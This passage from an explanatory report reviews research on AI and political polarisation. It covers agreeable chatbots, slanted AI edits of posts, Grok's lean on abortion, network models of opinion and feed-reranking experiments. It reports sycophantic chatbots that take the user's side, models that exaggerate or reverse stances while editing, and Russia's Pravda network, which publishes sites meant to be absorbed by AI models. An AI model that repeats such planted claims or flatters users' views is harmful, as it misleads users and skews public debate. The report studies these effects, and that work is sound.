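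Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, at least immediately afterwards, while the disagreeable chatbot reduced both extremity and certainty. The second experiment extended the test to GPT-5 and to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. These results partly fill the gap left by Kalla's trial, which did not test reinforcement.

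The third experiment compared agreeable chatbots that supplied facts on the user's side with ones that only validated the user's opinion. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain users' views became, while validation accounted for most of users' enjoyment. This matches the evidence that much of the effect of open persuasion comes from information. Removing compliments from a chatbot's answers might therefore do little to reduce polarisation if its choice of facts stayed one-sided.

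Participants saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. They also preferred the agreeable one and used it when they could choose. Users are therefore less likely to notice reinforcement than Kalla's kind of hidden persuasion, and more likely to return to a chatbot that provides it. If people picked assistants that agreed with them, liberals and conservatives could end up using different chatbots. The two groups could then move apart even if each chatbot had the same lean for all its users and no memory feature.

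The agreeable chatbots in these experiments were explicitly instructed to take the user's side, whereas the lean that Princeton CITP found was a slight change in emphasis. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of which way a personal lean would push people than of how far an ordinary ChatGPT answer would push them. The conversations were also brief. A longer study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, followed people for three weeks and found that sycophantic AI changed how they approached their closest relationships, but it was not about political views.

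### Websites written for chatbots to read

A chatbot can also pass on a lean that somebody has planted in its sources. A person or government can publish websites meant mainly for AI systems, hoping that models will learn from them in training or find them in web searches. The chatbot's users may then encounter the message without visiting the site. Even if the answer links to the site, they may not know who built it or why.

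A Russian network called Pravda is an early example. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 across 150 web domains. It only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that its likely purpose was to influence AI models rather than attract human readers.

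NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of cases, refuted it in 48% and gave no answer in 18%. The 33% applies only to questions about those stories. The test can't show that the chatbots got the stories from Pravda, since the same claims were available from the outlets it copied. The models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

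Ordinary political campaigns also try to influence what chatbots find, usually by publishing material under their own names. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reports that two former analytics chiefs from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign built a tool that tracks what ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok tell people about candidates and which sources they use. A study covered in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots mostly cited news coverage, but that the strongest individual sources were explainers, including some on party and campaign websites. The study recommended that campaigns publish clearer material on each issue. Voters who read this material on a candidate's site know that it presents the campaign's case, but they may not realise this when a chatbot summarises it.

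The company that runs the chatbot can limit this influence by choosing the sources itself. Before the midterms, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into the product. In the audit a week after the election, none of the answers cited it. The sources behind an answer can therefore change quickly without users doing anything, though Princeton CITP can't show that this change caused the increase in open recommendations.

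A planted website would usually make answers lean the same way for everyone, because anyone who asks the same question could receive the same claim. A chatbot's memory of its users could change who receives it. When Hagar gave models a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media, they cited sources of misinformation or conspiracy theories 6.3 percentage points more often, although the effect varied considerably between models. The search results were the same with and without the memory, so the memory changed which of them the models cited. With this kind of memory, a false story could reach the people most inclined to believe it more often than it reached people who might dispute it.

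## AI that edits or explains what people say to each other

A slanted chatbot answer mostly affects the person who asked for it. When an AI system edits a post before it is published, or explains it to readers, a slant can reach everyone who sees the post. Researchers call this use of AI "AI-mediated communication". Suppose a resident writes "The road charge might help with the air near the school" and clicks a button labelled "Improve". The platform's AI suggests "Cleaner air for our children starts with the road charge!", and the resident likes it and publishes it. Neighbours now see a committed supporter instead of someone mildly in favour, and some may shift their own views a little.

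LinkedIn offered a button like this for more than two years before withdrawing it, and the social network X has one that asks its chatbot, Grok, to explain a post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured the slant that AI models add when they edit or explain text, then built a mathematical model of what could happen to opinion if many people in a network used such tools.

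### How far edits moved posts on contested topics

The team tested nine models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and eight that anyone can download. The models either improved old Twitter posts or drafted new posts from one-sentence arguments, on 13 topics such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The requests were ordinary, such as making a post more engaging or polished, and the models had standing instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

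The researchers scored each text by converting it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each topic, the researchers averaged the embeddings of human texts labelled "in favour" and, separately, those labelled "against". A new text scored between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), depending on which average it was closer to. The researchers then combined the scores from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. This method put about 87% of the human Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side.

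The bias of an edit is the post's score after editing minus its score before. One post joked that wanting a better world for everyone must make its feminist author ugly. A Llama model turned it into a proud declaration of support for equality, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.97, a bias of 0.27. A single result like this could just mean that the model makes every post more emphatic, so the researchers averaged over equal numbers of posts for and against each topic. If a model only added emphasis, the rises on one side and the falls on the other would roughly cancel.

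Overall, Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted the Twitter posts towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models mostly shifted them in the same directions, though a few showed no clear direction on some topics.

These averages leave out edits that moved a post to the other side of the midpoint, because people would probably not publish a post that contradicts their own view. Tsirtsis and colleagues counted those edits separately. The table shows the percentage of Twitter posts that changed sides.

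| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B, in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 17% | 2% | 6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma did, and its few reversals on atheism did not go mainly in Gemma's direction. But on feminism and climate change, its reversals were just as one-sided as Gemma's. Some reversals seem to come from misreading the post rather than from political bias. For example, a sarcastic post about cracking ice carried a hashtag that called climate change a hoax. A Ministral model treated the alarm as sincere and replaced the hashtag with one in favour of climate action. An author would probably notice a change that large, so smaller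 shifts are more likely to reach readers.

The scores are also an imperfect measure of opinion. They show how confidently software places a text on one side, not how strongly the author feels. For example, a post by someone worried about ending up as a vicar scored 0.23 on atheism, and an edited version that asked for prayers scored 0.06, but the author may not have been thinking about atheism. The scores do seem to pick up something political, because giving Gemma conservative or liberal instructions moved its edits in the expected directions. But a bias of 0.04 on this scale may not be equivalent to 4 points on an opinion survey.

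A model's stated opinions only partly predict which way it will edit people's posts. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models expressed positive opinions of atheism when asked directly, but their edits tended to push posts against it. Asking a chatbot for its opinion is therefore a poor way to find out how it will edit other people's posts.

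### Mild views that come out strong

A directional lean moves everyone towards the same side. An AI system can also exaggerate, making mild supporters and mild opponents sound like strong ones. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that stance. The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read the argument and chose the stance it expressed.

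The researchers repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions. None of the nine models recovered the original stance more than 70% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 59% of the time. It recovered "agree strongly" almost every time but "agree" only 15% of the time. It turned about 82% of moderate stances into the strong stance on the same side. Shifts from strong to moderate were very rare.

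Liu and colleagues tried several remedies, such as giving the model examples or asking it to check its work, but most made little difference. The best result came from having GPT-5.4 reason for longer and review its answers as an impartial third party would, which raised the overall rate to 78%. Even then, about 30% of moderate stances became strong ones.

Some of this drift comes from the AI reader rather than the AI writer. In a small check on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments. When the model was told to disagree moderately, most human readers did not see strong disagreement in its arguments, but GPT-5.4 did. When it was told to agree that AI should be abandoned, most human readers thought all 20 of its arguments disagreed, so GPT-5.4 had reversed the stance while writing. The check covered only one proposition, and an unusual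 one to put to an AI model.

The setup also gives the model much less than a real draft would, since a model that receives only the word "agree" has to invent the reasons and the tone. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs on political issues, then had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produce another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI's version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

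More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. With AI, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Across all the qualities rated on such scales, the average distortion was about half as large when the AI improved or rewrote a full paragraph as when it worked from a rating alone. AI therefore does seem to make writers' views look exaggerated to human readers, but *Stance Drift* probably overstates how much this happens when someone supplies a complete draft.

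Exaggeration is also hard to remove. In a follow-up experiment, an instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce it. It fell by about half when the AI generated several versions and software selected the one it predicted would distort the stance least. Writers liked the selected versions less, partly because these made them sound less confident and less clear. A company that wants people to use its writing tool therefore has some reason to leave the exaggeration in.

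AI-written text does not always express a stronger opinion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use it, so those without a firm view may have been more likely to let it write for them. The result may differ from those of the other two studies because of what people gave the model. A model can exaggerate a stance it is given, but may write an essay that takes no side if it is given only a question.

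Abdulhai and colleagues also found that models changed the meaning of text when told to correct only grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In Claude Haiku's version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, reversing the student's reason. The model also dropped the "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

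People can also use AI edits deliberately to soften disagreement. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) had a model rewrite news items in less emotional language that suited conservative readers, and found that such edits can make people more receptive to news from the other side. The model was told to keep all facts and core viewpoints, but one rewrite said that a policy "could permit" discrimination, which is a weaker claim than saying that it permits discrimination. Such edits may make a claim easier for opponents to accept partly by changing its meaning.

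### Grok's explanations of posts about abortion

X's "Explain this post" button leaves the post unchanged and adds three short points of background written by Grok. Tsirtsis and colleagues could study it closely because X has published the instructions that Grok receives. Using those instructions, with web search switched on, they had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts that were still online, five times each. GPT-5.4 then labelled each of the resulting 1,170 claims as in favour of abortion, against it or neutral.

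When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its position and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% when the post was pro-life. The researchers calculated a support bias of 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38), which is the share of claims that back pro-life posts minus the share that back pro-choice posts. The opposition bias, which compares how often Grok contradicted each side, was 0.04, also in the pro-life direction.

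The team then removed each of the four guidelines in X's instructions in turn. In one, X tells Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", and to remain objective. ("Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without caring who objects.) Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20, most of the total. Without it, neither bias was distinguishable from zero. No other guideline significantly increased both biases.

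This is unusually good evidence about where a slant comes from, because the researchers changed only one sentence of the instructions. That sentence doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended this effect. Perhaps Grok treats the pro-choice position as mainstream and therefore challenges it, though the audit didn't test that. Outsiders could find the problem because X published the instructions, but someone reading an explanation has no reason to look them up.

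The audit covers one topic, posts from 2016 and one version of Grok (4.1 Fast). It also relies on another AI model to judge which side a claim favours, although the comparison between guidelines should be less sensitive to that model's biases. It measures what Grok writes rather than what readers conclude from it.

Apart from its pro-life bias, Grok supported the post it was explaining much more often than it contradicted it, whether the post was pro-life or pro-choice. This matters for polarisation because, if people mainly ask for explanations of posts they already agree with, most of them will get extra reasons for their existing view. Pro-life readers would get more of these reasons than pro-choice readers.

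### How a small bias could spread through a network

The measurements above concern single posts. To work out how repeated edits could affect a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the original model, people are partly influenced by others but never fully abandon their initial view. This is why the population usually settles into stable disagreement rather than consensus, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains.

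In the version with AI, each person updates their view in every round like this:

new view = λ × innate view + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' views after AI editing

- Views run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).
- The innate view is the one the person holds at the start, and it never changes.
- λ (lambda) is the person's stubbornness, the weight they give to their innate view. At λ = 0.3, it makes up 30% of their new view and their neighbours supply the other 70%.
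- The neighbours are the people whose posts they read. Some can count for more than others in the average.

The simplest form of AI editing in the model is

f(x) = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here x is the author's view and f(x) is the view that readers see. The AI leaves only one view unchanged, ν (nu), which Tsirtsis and colleagues call the neutral point, although it need not be politically neutral. The value of m measures how much of the author's view survives. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, someone who holds a view of 0.5 appears to hold 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. Someone at 0.9 appears to be at 0.86, so the edit makes very strong supporters look slightly less supportive.

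If the average view in the population is 0.5, this AI adds an average of 0.04 to people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. If λ is 0.3 for everyone, readers give 70% weight to what they see, so the average view rises by 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028 in the first round. In the second round, people's posts already reflect this rise, and the AI edits those posts too, which brings the total rise to 0.044. The total reaches 0.052 after three rounds and 0.060 after five, and it levels off at about 0.064.

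As in the earlier calculation of how repeated nudges add up, the total levels off at e/(1 − r). Here e, the push in each round, is 0.028, and r, the share that survives from one round to the next, is m × (1 − λ), or 0.56. The total is therefore 0.028/0.44, or about 0.064. People's attachment to their innate views and the AI's pull towards its neutral point, rather than forgetting, limit this total.

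The general result is that the long-run shift in average opinion equals the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, this factor is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. The network amplifies the bias when the factor is greater than 1, which happens whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With m = 0.8, this means λ must be below about 0.44. The proof also assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that each person's total influence on others equals others' total influence on them. The second condition would hold among friends who influence each other equally, but not in a network that includes a celebrity with a million followers.

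The shift can be small even when the factor is large. The table compares an AI that changes posts considerably with one that changes them slightly, both with ν = 0.7 and an average innate view of 0.5.

| Stubbornness (λ) | m = 0.8, one-off bias 0.04 | m = 0.95, one-off bias 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 times, shift of 0.129 | 6.2 times, shift of 0.062 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 times, shift of 0.064 | 2.1 times, shift of 0.021 |
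| 0.5 | 0.8 times, shift of 0.033 | 0.95 times, shift of 0.010 |

The lighter edits have the larger factor in every row but produce the smaller shift. Stubbornness also has a large effect. If people give half the weight to their innate view, the network slightly reduces the bias instead of amplifying it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations without some of these simplifications. They used a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts and 1.8 million follower links, and replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma's edits. A random share of users had AI edit all their posts, and the rest never used it. In one simulation about abortion, 60% of users started opposed. As the share of AI users grew, the long-run average opinion moved towards "in favour", the direction of Gemma's bias. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

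When 60% of users used AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That was the highest figure across many combinations of settings, so it shouldn't be read as typical. In the straight-line version, the factor can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 would take a λ of about 0.1 or less, which means people would take at least 90% of their view from what their neighbours seemed to think. The fitted curves don't have to obey that limit, but the simulations also produced larger shifts when users were less stubborn. Shifts were largest when the two sides were nearly equal and the AI favoured the slightly smaller one.

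### Two camps, one assistant or two

Tsirtsis and colleagues report how average opinion moves, but not how far apart people end up. As an illustration, the calculation below, which is not from their paper, extends their straight-line model to two camps.

Suppose the camps are equal in size, with innate views of 0.3 and 0.7 on the road charge, and each hears only its own members. Without AI, each camp keeps hearing the view it already holds, so the gap stays at 0.40. *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (2026) makes the more general point that mixing mainly with like-minded people need not increase divergence if everyone averages what they hear.

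Now let AI edit every post, with λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8 as before. Each camp ends up at

long-run view = innate view + 0.32 × (ν − innate view)

where 0.32 is the amplification factor multiplied by 1 − m. If both camps use an assistant with a neutral point of 0.5, they move to 0.36 and 0.64, and the gap narrows from 0.40 to about 0.27. If the lower camp's assistant has a neutral point of 0.1 and the upper camp's has 0.9, they move to 0.24 and 0.76, and the gap widens to about 0.53.

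The table adds two more cases. In one, both camps use an assistant that favours the charge. In the other, they share an assistant that exaggerates, making each view appear a tenth further from 0.5 than it is. The last column shows the results if a quarter of what each person reads comes from the other camp.

| AI editing | Lower camp | Upper camp | Gap | Gap with some contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
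| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Shared, neutral point 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Shared, neutral point 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Separate, neutral points 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Shared, exaggerates by a tenth | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

If both camps use the same assistant, the gap between them narrows, as in the earlier example of residents who share a writing assistant. Here it narrows by the same amount wherever the assistant's neutral point lies. Separate assistants widen the gap only if their neutral points are further apart than the camps already are. For example, two assistants with neutral points at 0.4 and 0.6 would bring these camps closer together.

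The exaggerating assistant widens the gap almost as much as the two separate assistants do, even though both camps use the same product and it favours neither side. It makes each post sound only slightly too strong, but readers move towards what they see and write stronger posts, which the assistant then exaggerates too. The paper's straight-line formula can't represent this because it requires m to be below 1, which means every edit brings views closer together. An assistant that exaggerates by a tenth has an m of 1.1.

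Whether AI editing would narrow or widen the gap therefore depends largely on whether m is below or above 1, and the evidence is mixed. Human readers thought AI made writers seem more extreme, which suggests a value above 1. Essays written mostly by AI took a side less often, which suggests a value below 1. Different model families lean in similar directions on most topics, so people are unlikely to get neutral points as far apart as 0.1 and 0.9 just by choosing different general-purpose assistants. A difference that large would probably require assistants designed for one side, or a memory feature with a much stronger effect than the small lean Princeton CITP measured in ChatGPT.

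Contact between the camps affects the gap between them more than any of these edits. If a quarter of what people read comes from the other side, the gap falls to 0.18 without AI and to 0.24 or less in every other case. This result depends on the model's assumption that hearing an opposing view always draws people towards it, which fits the laboratory experiments by Takács and colleagues described earlier.

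### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that people who use AI do so for every post. If AI edited only one post in ten, at random, the shift of 0.064 in the main example would fall to about 0.009. The shift also lasts only as long as the editing continues. Once the editing stopped, the shift would shrink by 30% in each round, because people's innate views had never changed. The paper doesn't specify whether a round is a day or a month, so the model can't be used to predict how quickly any of this would happen.

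In one variant, Tsirtsis and colleagues let people use AI less as their views became stronger, and the shift in average opinion grew. They also let people become less stubborn when their neighbours disagreed with them, which made the shift smaller. Both results are the opposite of what one might expect, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting the effect of a more realistic assumption without running the simulation.

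The model probably understates the effect in one respect because it treats innate views as fixed. In the model, an edit changes what readers see but not the author's own view, whereas writers in the autocomplete experiments described earlier also shifted their own attitudes. The resident who published the enthusiastic version of their post might therefore become more enthusiastic, and some of that shift would remain after the editing stopped.

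The network is also fixed, so people follow the same accounts for all 100 rounds of a simulation. A real user who sees increasingly strident posts may unfollow the people who write them. That would shift the two camps from the conditions in the last column of the table towards those in the column before it, where every gap is wider. The simulations also picked AI users at random, and a directional bias could have more effect if the AI's most frequent users had large audiences.

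Readers in the model treat an edited post as the author's real view. The blind ratings that Röttger and colleagues collected support this assumption for strangers who don't suspect AI. Friends who know the author might discount the enthusiasm, as might anyone who recognises the AI's style. If readers ignored half of the AI's changes, the long-run shift in the main example would fall from 0.064 to about 0.038. It falls by less than half because a lighter edit has a larger amplification factor.

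There is also some evidence that AI-edited text is more persuasive than the original. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, nearly 8,000 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. Paragraphs written with AI moved readers 1.4 points further towards the writer's position, on a 100-point scale, than the writers' own versions. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed this little. However, the AI changed weak writing more than strong writing, so some of the 2.9 points may be due to the poor quality of the originals rather than to the change in how the writer came across.

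That experiment measured one step, the effect of a paragraph on its reader. The amplification result also depends on the reader writing something, having AI edit it and influencing somebody else with it, and nobody has yet observed that whole sequence among real users. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform. Such a study would have to switch the editing tool on or off for whole communities rather than individuals, because users without the tool would still read posts by neighbours who had it. It would also have to follow people for longer than a single session, since in the main example less than half of the eventual shift appears in the first round.

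## Feeds reordered by a language model

An AI system can influence opinion without writing or editing any text, by choosing which posts people see first. Suppose forty of the resident's neighbours have posted about the road charge. Twenty discuss bus times and parking, and the other twenty call their opponents snobs or freeloaders. If the resident reads only the first twenty posts, they could think the town is having a calm discussion or a vicious fight, depending on the order.

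*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. It tested whether the order of posts changes how people feel about the other party. The team's earlier preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

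### How the posts moved

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension. For three days the extension only recorded what they saw. For the next seven, it processed their "For You" feed, the one X's own algorithm puts together, in these steps:

1. X sent a batch of about 35 posts, and the extension intercepted it before anything appeared on the screen.
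2. A small language model picked out the political posts.
3. A larger one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post. Four asked whether it expressed dislike of the other party's supporters, unwillingness to mix with them, opposition to working with them, or support for violence against them. The others covered support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, distrust of people in general, and a biased reading of political facts.
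4. The number of yes answers gave the post a score from 0 to 8. The researchers treated a score of 4 or more as hostile.
5. The extension changed the position of hostile posts and passed the feed on to the browser, about three seconds late.

The team ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved every hostile post down the feed by its position × its score × 10 places. A post in third place with a score of 5 would drop 150 places. Many participants would have stopped scrolling before they reached it, since the median participant saw 94 posts a day.

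In the second experiment, with 529 people, the extension reordered the feed and also added hostile posts at random positions. It could not search the whole of X for these posts, so it took them from the feeds of other participants with the same politics. All the posts were still written by real users.

### Warmth, anger and what people noticed

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 before the experiment and the day after it ended. They also answered short surveys that appeared among the posts. The table shows the differences from the control groups.

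| Measure | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | 91% fewer | 23% more |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Warmth moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% interval for the 2.1-degree change in the first experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06, and the interval for the second is similarly wide. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans.

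The surveys in the feed measure a more immediate reaction. In the first experiment, the extension placed each one just after a spot where X had put a hostile post, so the control group had often just read that post when the question appeared, while the treatment group had not. This may be why the difference in warmth was larger in the feed than the day after. The effects on anger and sadness were clear only in the feed, and the groups did not differ significantly in the emotions they reported when looking back over the week.

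Hostile posts had made up 10.6% of what people saw, or about ten a day for someone who read 94 posts. Hiding about nine of them a day for a week moved people by about two degrees.

Few people seem to have realised what the extension was doing. When the researchers asked whether it had affected their experience on X, 74% said they had noticed no impact. The figure was much the same in the treatment and control groups, and software could not identify people's group from their written answers. This makes it unlikely that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

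Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted. Their final survey came one day after the feeds returned to normal.

### What a reader of the feed cannot check

Reordering a feed leaves every post as it was written, so a reader cannot detect the slant by comparing a post with its original. Northeastern Global News quotes one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, as saying "We didn't remove anything." The only evidence of the slant is further down the feed, among posts the reader never reached. By contrast, a suspicious reader can compare a slanted summary with its source, and someone whose post was edited by AI can compare it with their draft.

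Comparing feeds with a neighbour would not help much either. Feeds differ from person to person and change by the minute, so two people would expect to see different posts.

Doubting individual posts gives readers only limited protection against a ranking with a hidden slant. A resident may dismiss each insult as one neighbour's bad temper and still conclude, after twenty of them, that people on the other side are unpleasant.

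### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no effect

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran much larger feed experiments around the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*.

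*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment in which users saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. Princeton SPIA (2023) describes another, in which 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a third experiment, in which 23,377 users saw about one-third less content from sources that shared their politics. None of the three detectably changed affective polarisation or other political attitudes.

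The experiments changed feeds differently from the one on X, in which Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by what they expressed. Chronological order reduced uncivil content on Facebook, but it increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram. These changes could have pushed people's feelings in opposite directions. The like-minded experiment selected posts by who had published them, so it was as likely to remove a polite post from the user's own side as an insulting one.

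They also made a much larger change to the posts they targeted, cutting hostile ones by 91%, compared with a cut of a third to posts from like-minded sources on Facebook. Political information and news made up only a small fraction of those Facebook posts, so the cut probably removed many non-political posts, such as family photographs. On X, almost a third of the posts participants saw were political, partly because the researchers admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

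The choice of outcome explains less, at least for the like-minded experiment, which also measured affective polarisation. That experiment had enough participants, too. If its two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error would be roughly 0.03 SD. Assuming an SD of 25 degrees, the two-degree effect on X would be about 0.08 SD, which the experiment should have detected. The most likely explanation is therefore that the Facebook changes were too small or poorly targeted, although people may also react differently to hostility on the two platforms.

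Critics argue that Meta changed its ordinary algorithm around the election, while the chronological-feed experiment was running. If so, the comparison group was not seeing Facebook's usual feed.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

Switching an algorithm off may also fail to undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this with 4,965 American X users in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned all participants to one of the two feeds for seven weeks.

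People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Across these questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which would be 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. People who switched the other way showed no detectable change in their views. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

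X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer posts by news organisations (11% of posts instead of 27%). It favoured posts that attracted likes and comments, so these differences could have arisen without anyone at X wanting to move opinion. An earlier study also found that the algorithm already gave priority to right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

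People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that, in chronological order, these users' feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would keep seeing those accounts. This could explain why a chronological feed had no effect in 2020, when users already followed accounts that the algorithm had recommended over the years. It doesn't explain why showing people less from like-minded sources had no effect.

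It also suggests that small influences can add up in a way that the earlier calculations of fading nudges left out. A user who follows an activist because of one recommended post keeps receiving that activist's posts every week, without any further push from the algorithm.

The comparison between switching on and off is weaker than the rest of the trial because people had chosen their original feeds. People who actively choose a chronological feed may react differently to political posts than other users do, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

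The 0.12 SD shift is about three and a half times the estimate for Kalla's hidden chatbot after eight weeks, though the margins of error overlap. Exposure may explain much of the difference, since people on X saw the algorithm's selection every time they opened the feed.

One of the researchers told PsyPost that effects of this size are small by the usual conventions, but appeared after only seven weeks, while people have been using algorithmic feeds for years. The trial's raw figures give some reason to doubt that longer use would produce a much larger effect. Anti-Zelensky sentiment was at 33% among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 41% among those who switched to the algorithmic feed, and also 41% among those who were already on the algorithmic feed and stayed there. The people who started on each feed differ in other ways, but this pattern is what one would expect if most of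 the shift happened within weeks and then levelled off.

### Months of friendlier rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether the effect on feelings builds up. A browser extension changed the desktop feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. It used five rankings, all of which relied on language models to find constructive posts. Two only reordered posts, and the other three added or replaced some.

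Averaged over all five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. A broader index, which also included questions about being friends with the other side's supporters, fell by 0.027 SD. Two rankings had statistically significant effects individually. One moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down (0.042 SD), and the other added news from 95 outlets across the political range (0.044 SD). A ranking that only moved constructive posts up had no significant effect, but its effect could not be reliably distinguished from that of the ranking that also moved outrage down.

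The 1.5 degrees and the 2.1 in the earlier experiment on X measure different things, although Stray and colleagues describe them as similar. Piccardi's 2.1 is a change in warmth towards the other party. Stray's 1.5 is a change in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. Part of that change came from people cooling towards their own side, so warmth towards opponents rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

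The effect does not seem to have built up over time. If every week of reordering had added another two degrees, four months would have produced a shift of more than 30. Participants in the longer trial probably saw less of the reordered feed each week, because they could still use the ordinary feeds on their phones, whereas Piccardi's were instructed to use X only in a browser. But even a tenth of that weekly gain, adding up without any loss, would have come to more than 3 degrees. The result fits the earlier formula in which repeated nudges reach a ceiling, and suggests that this ceiling is low.

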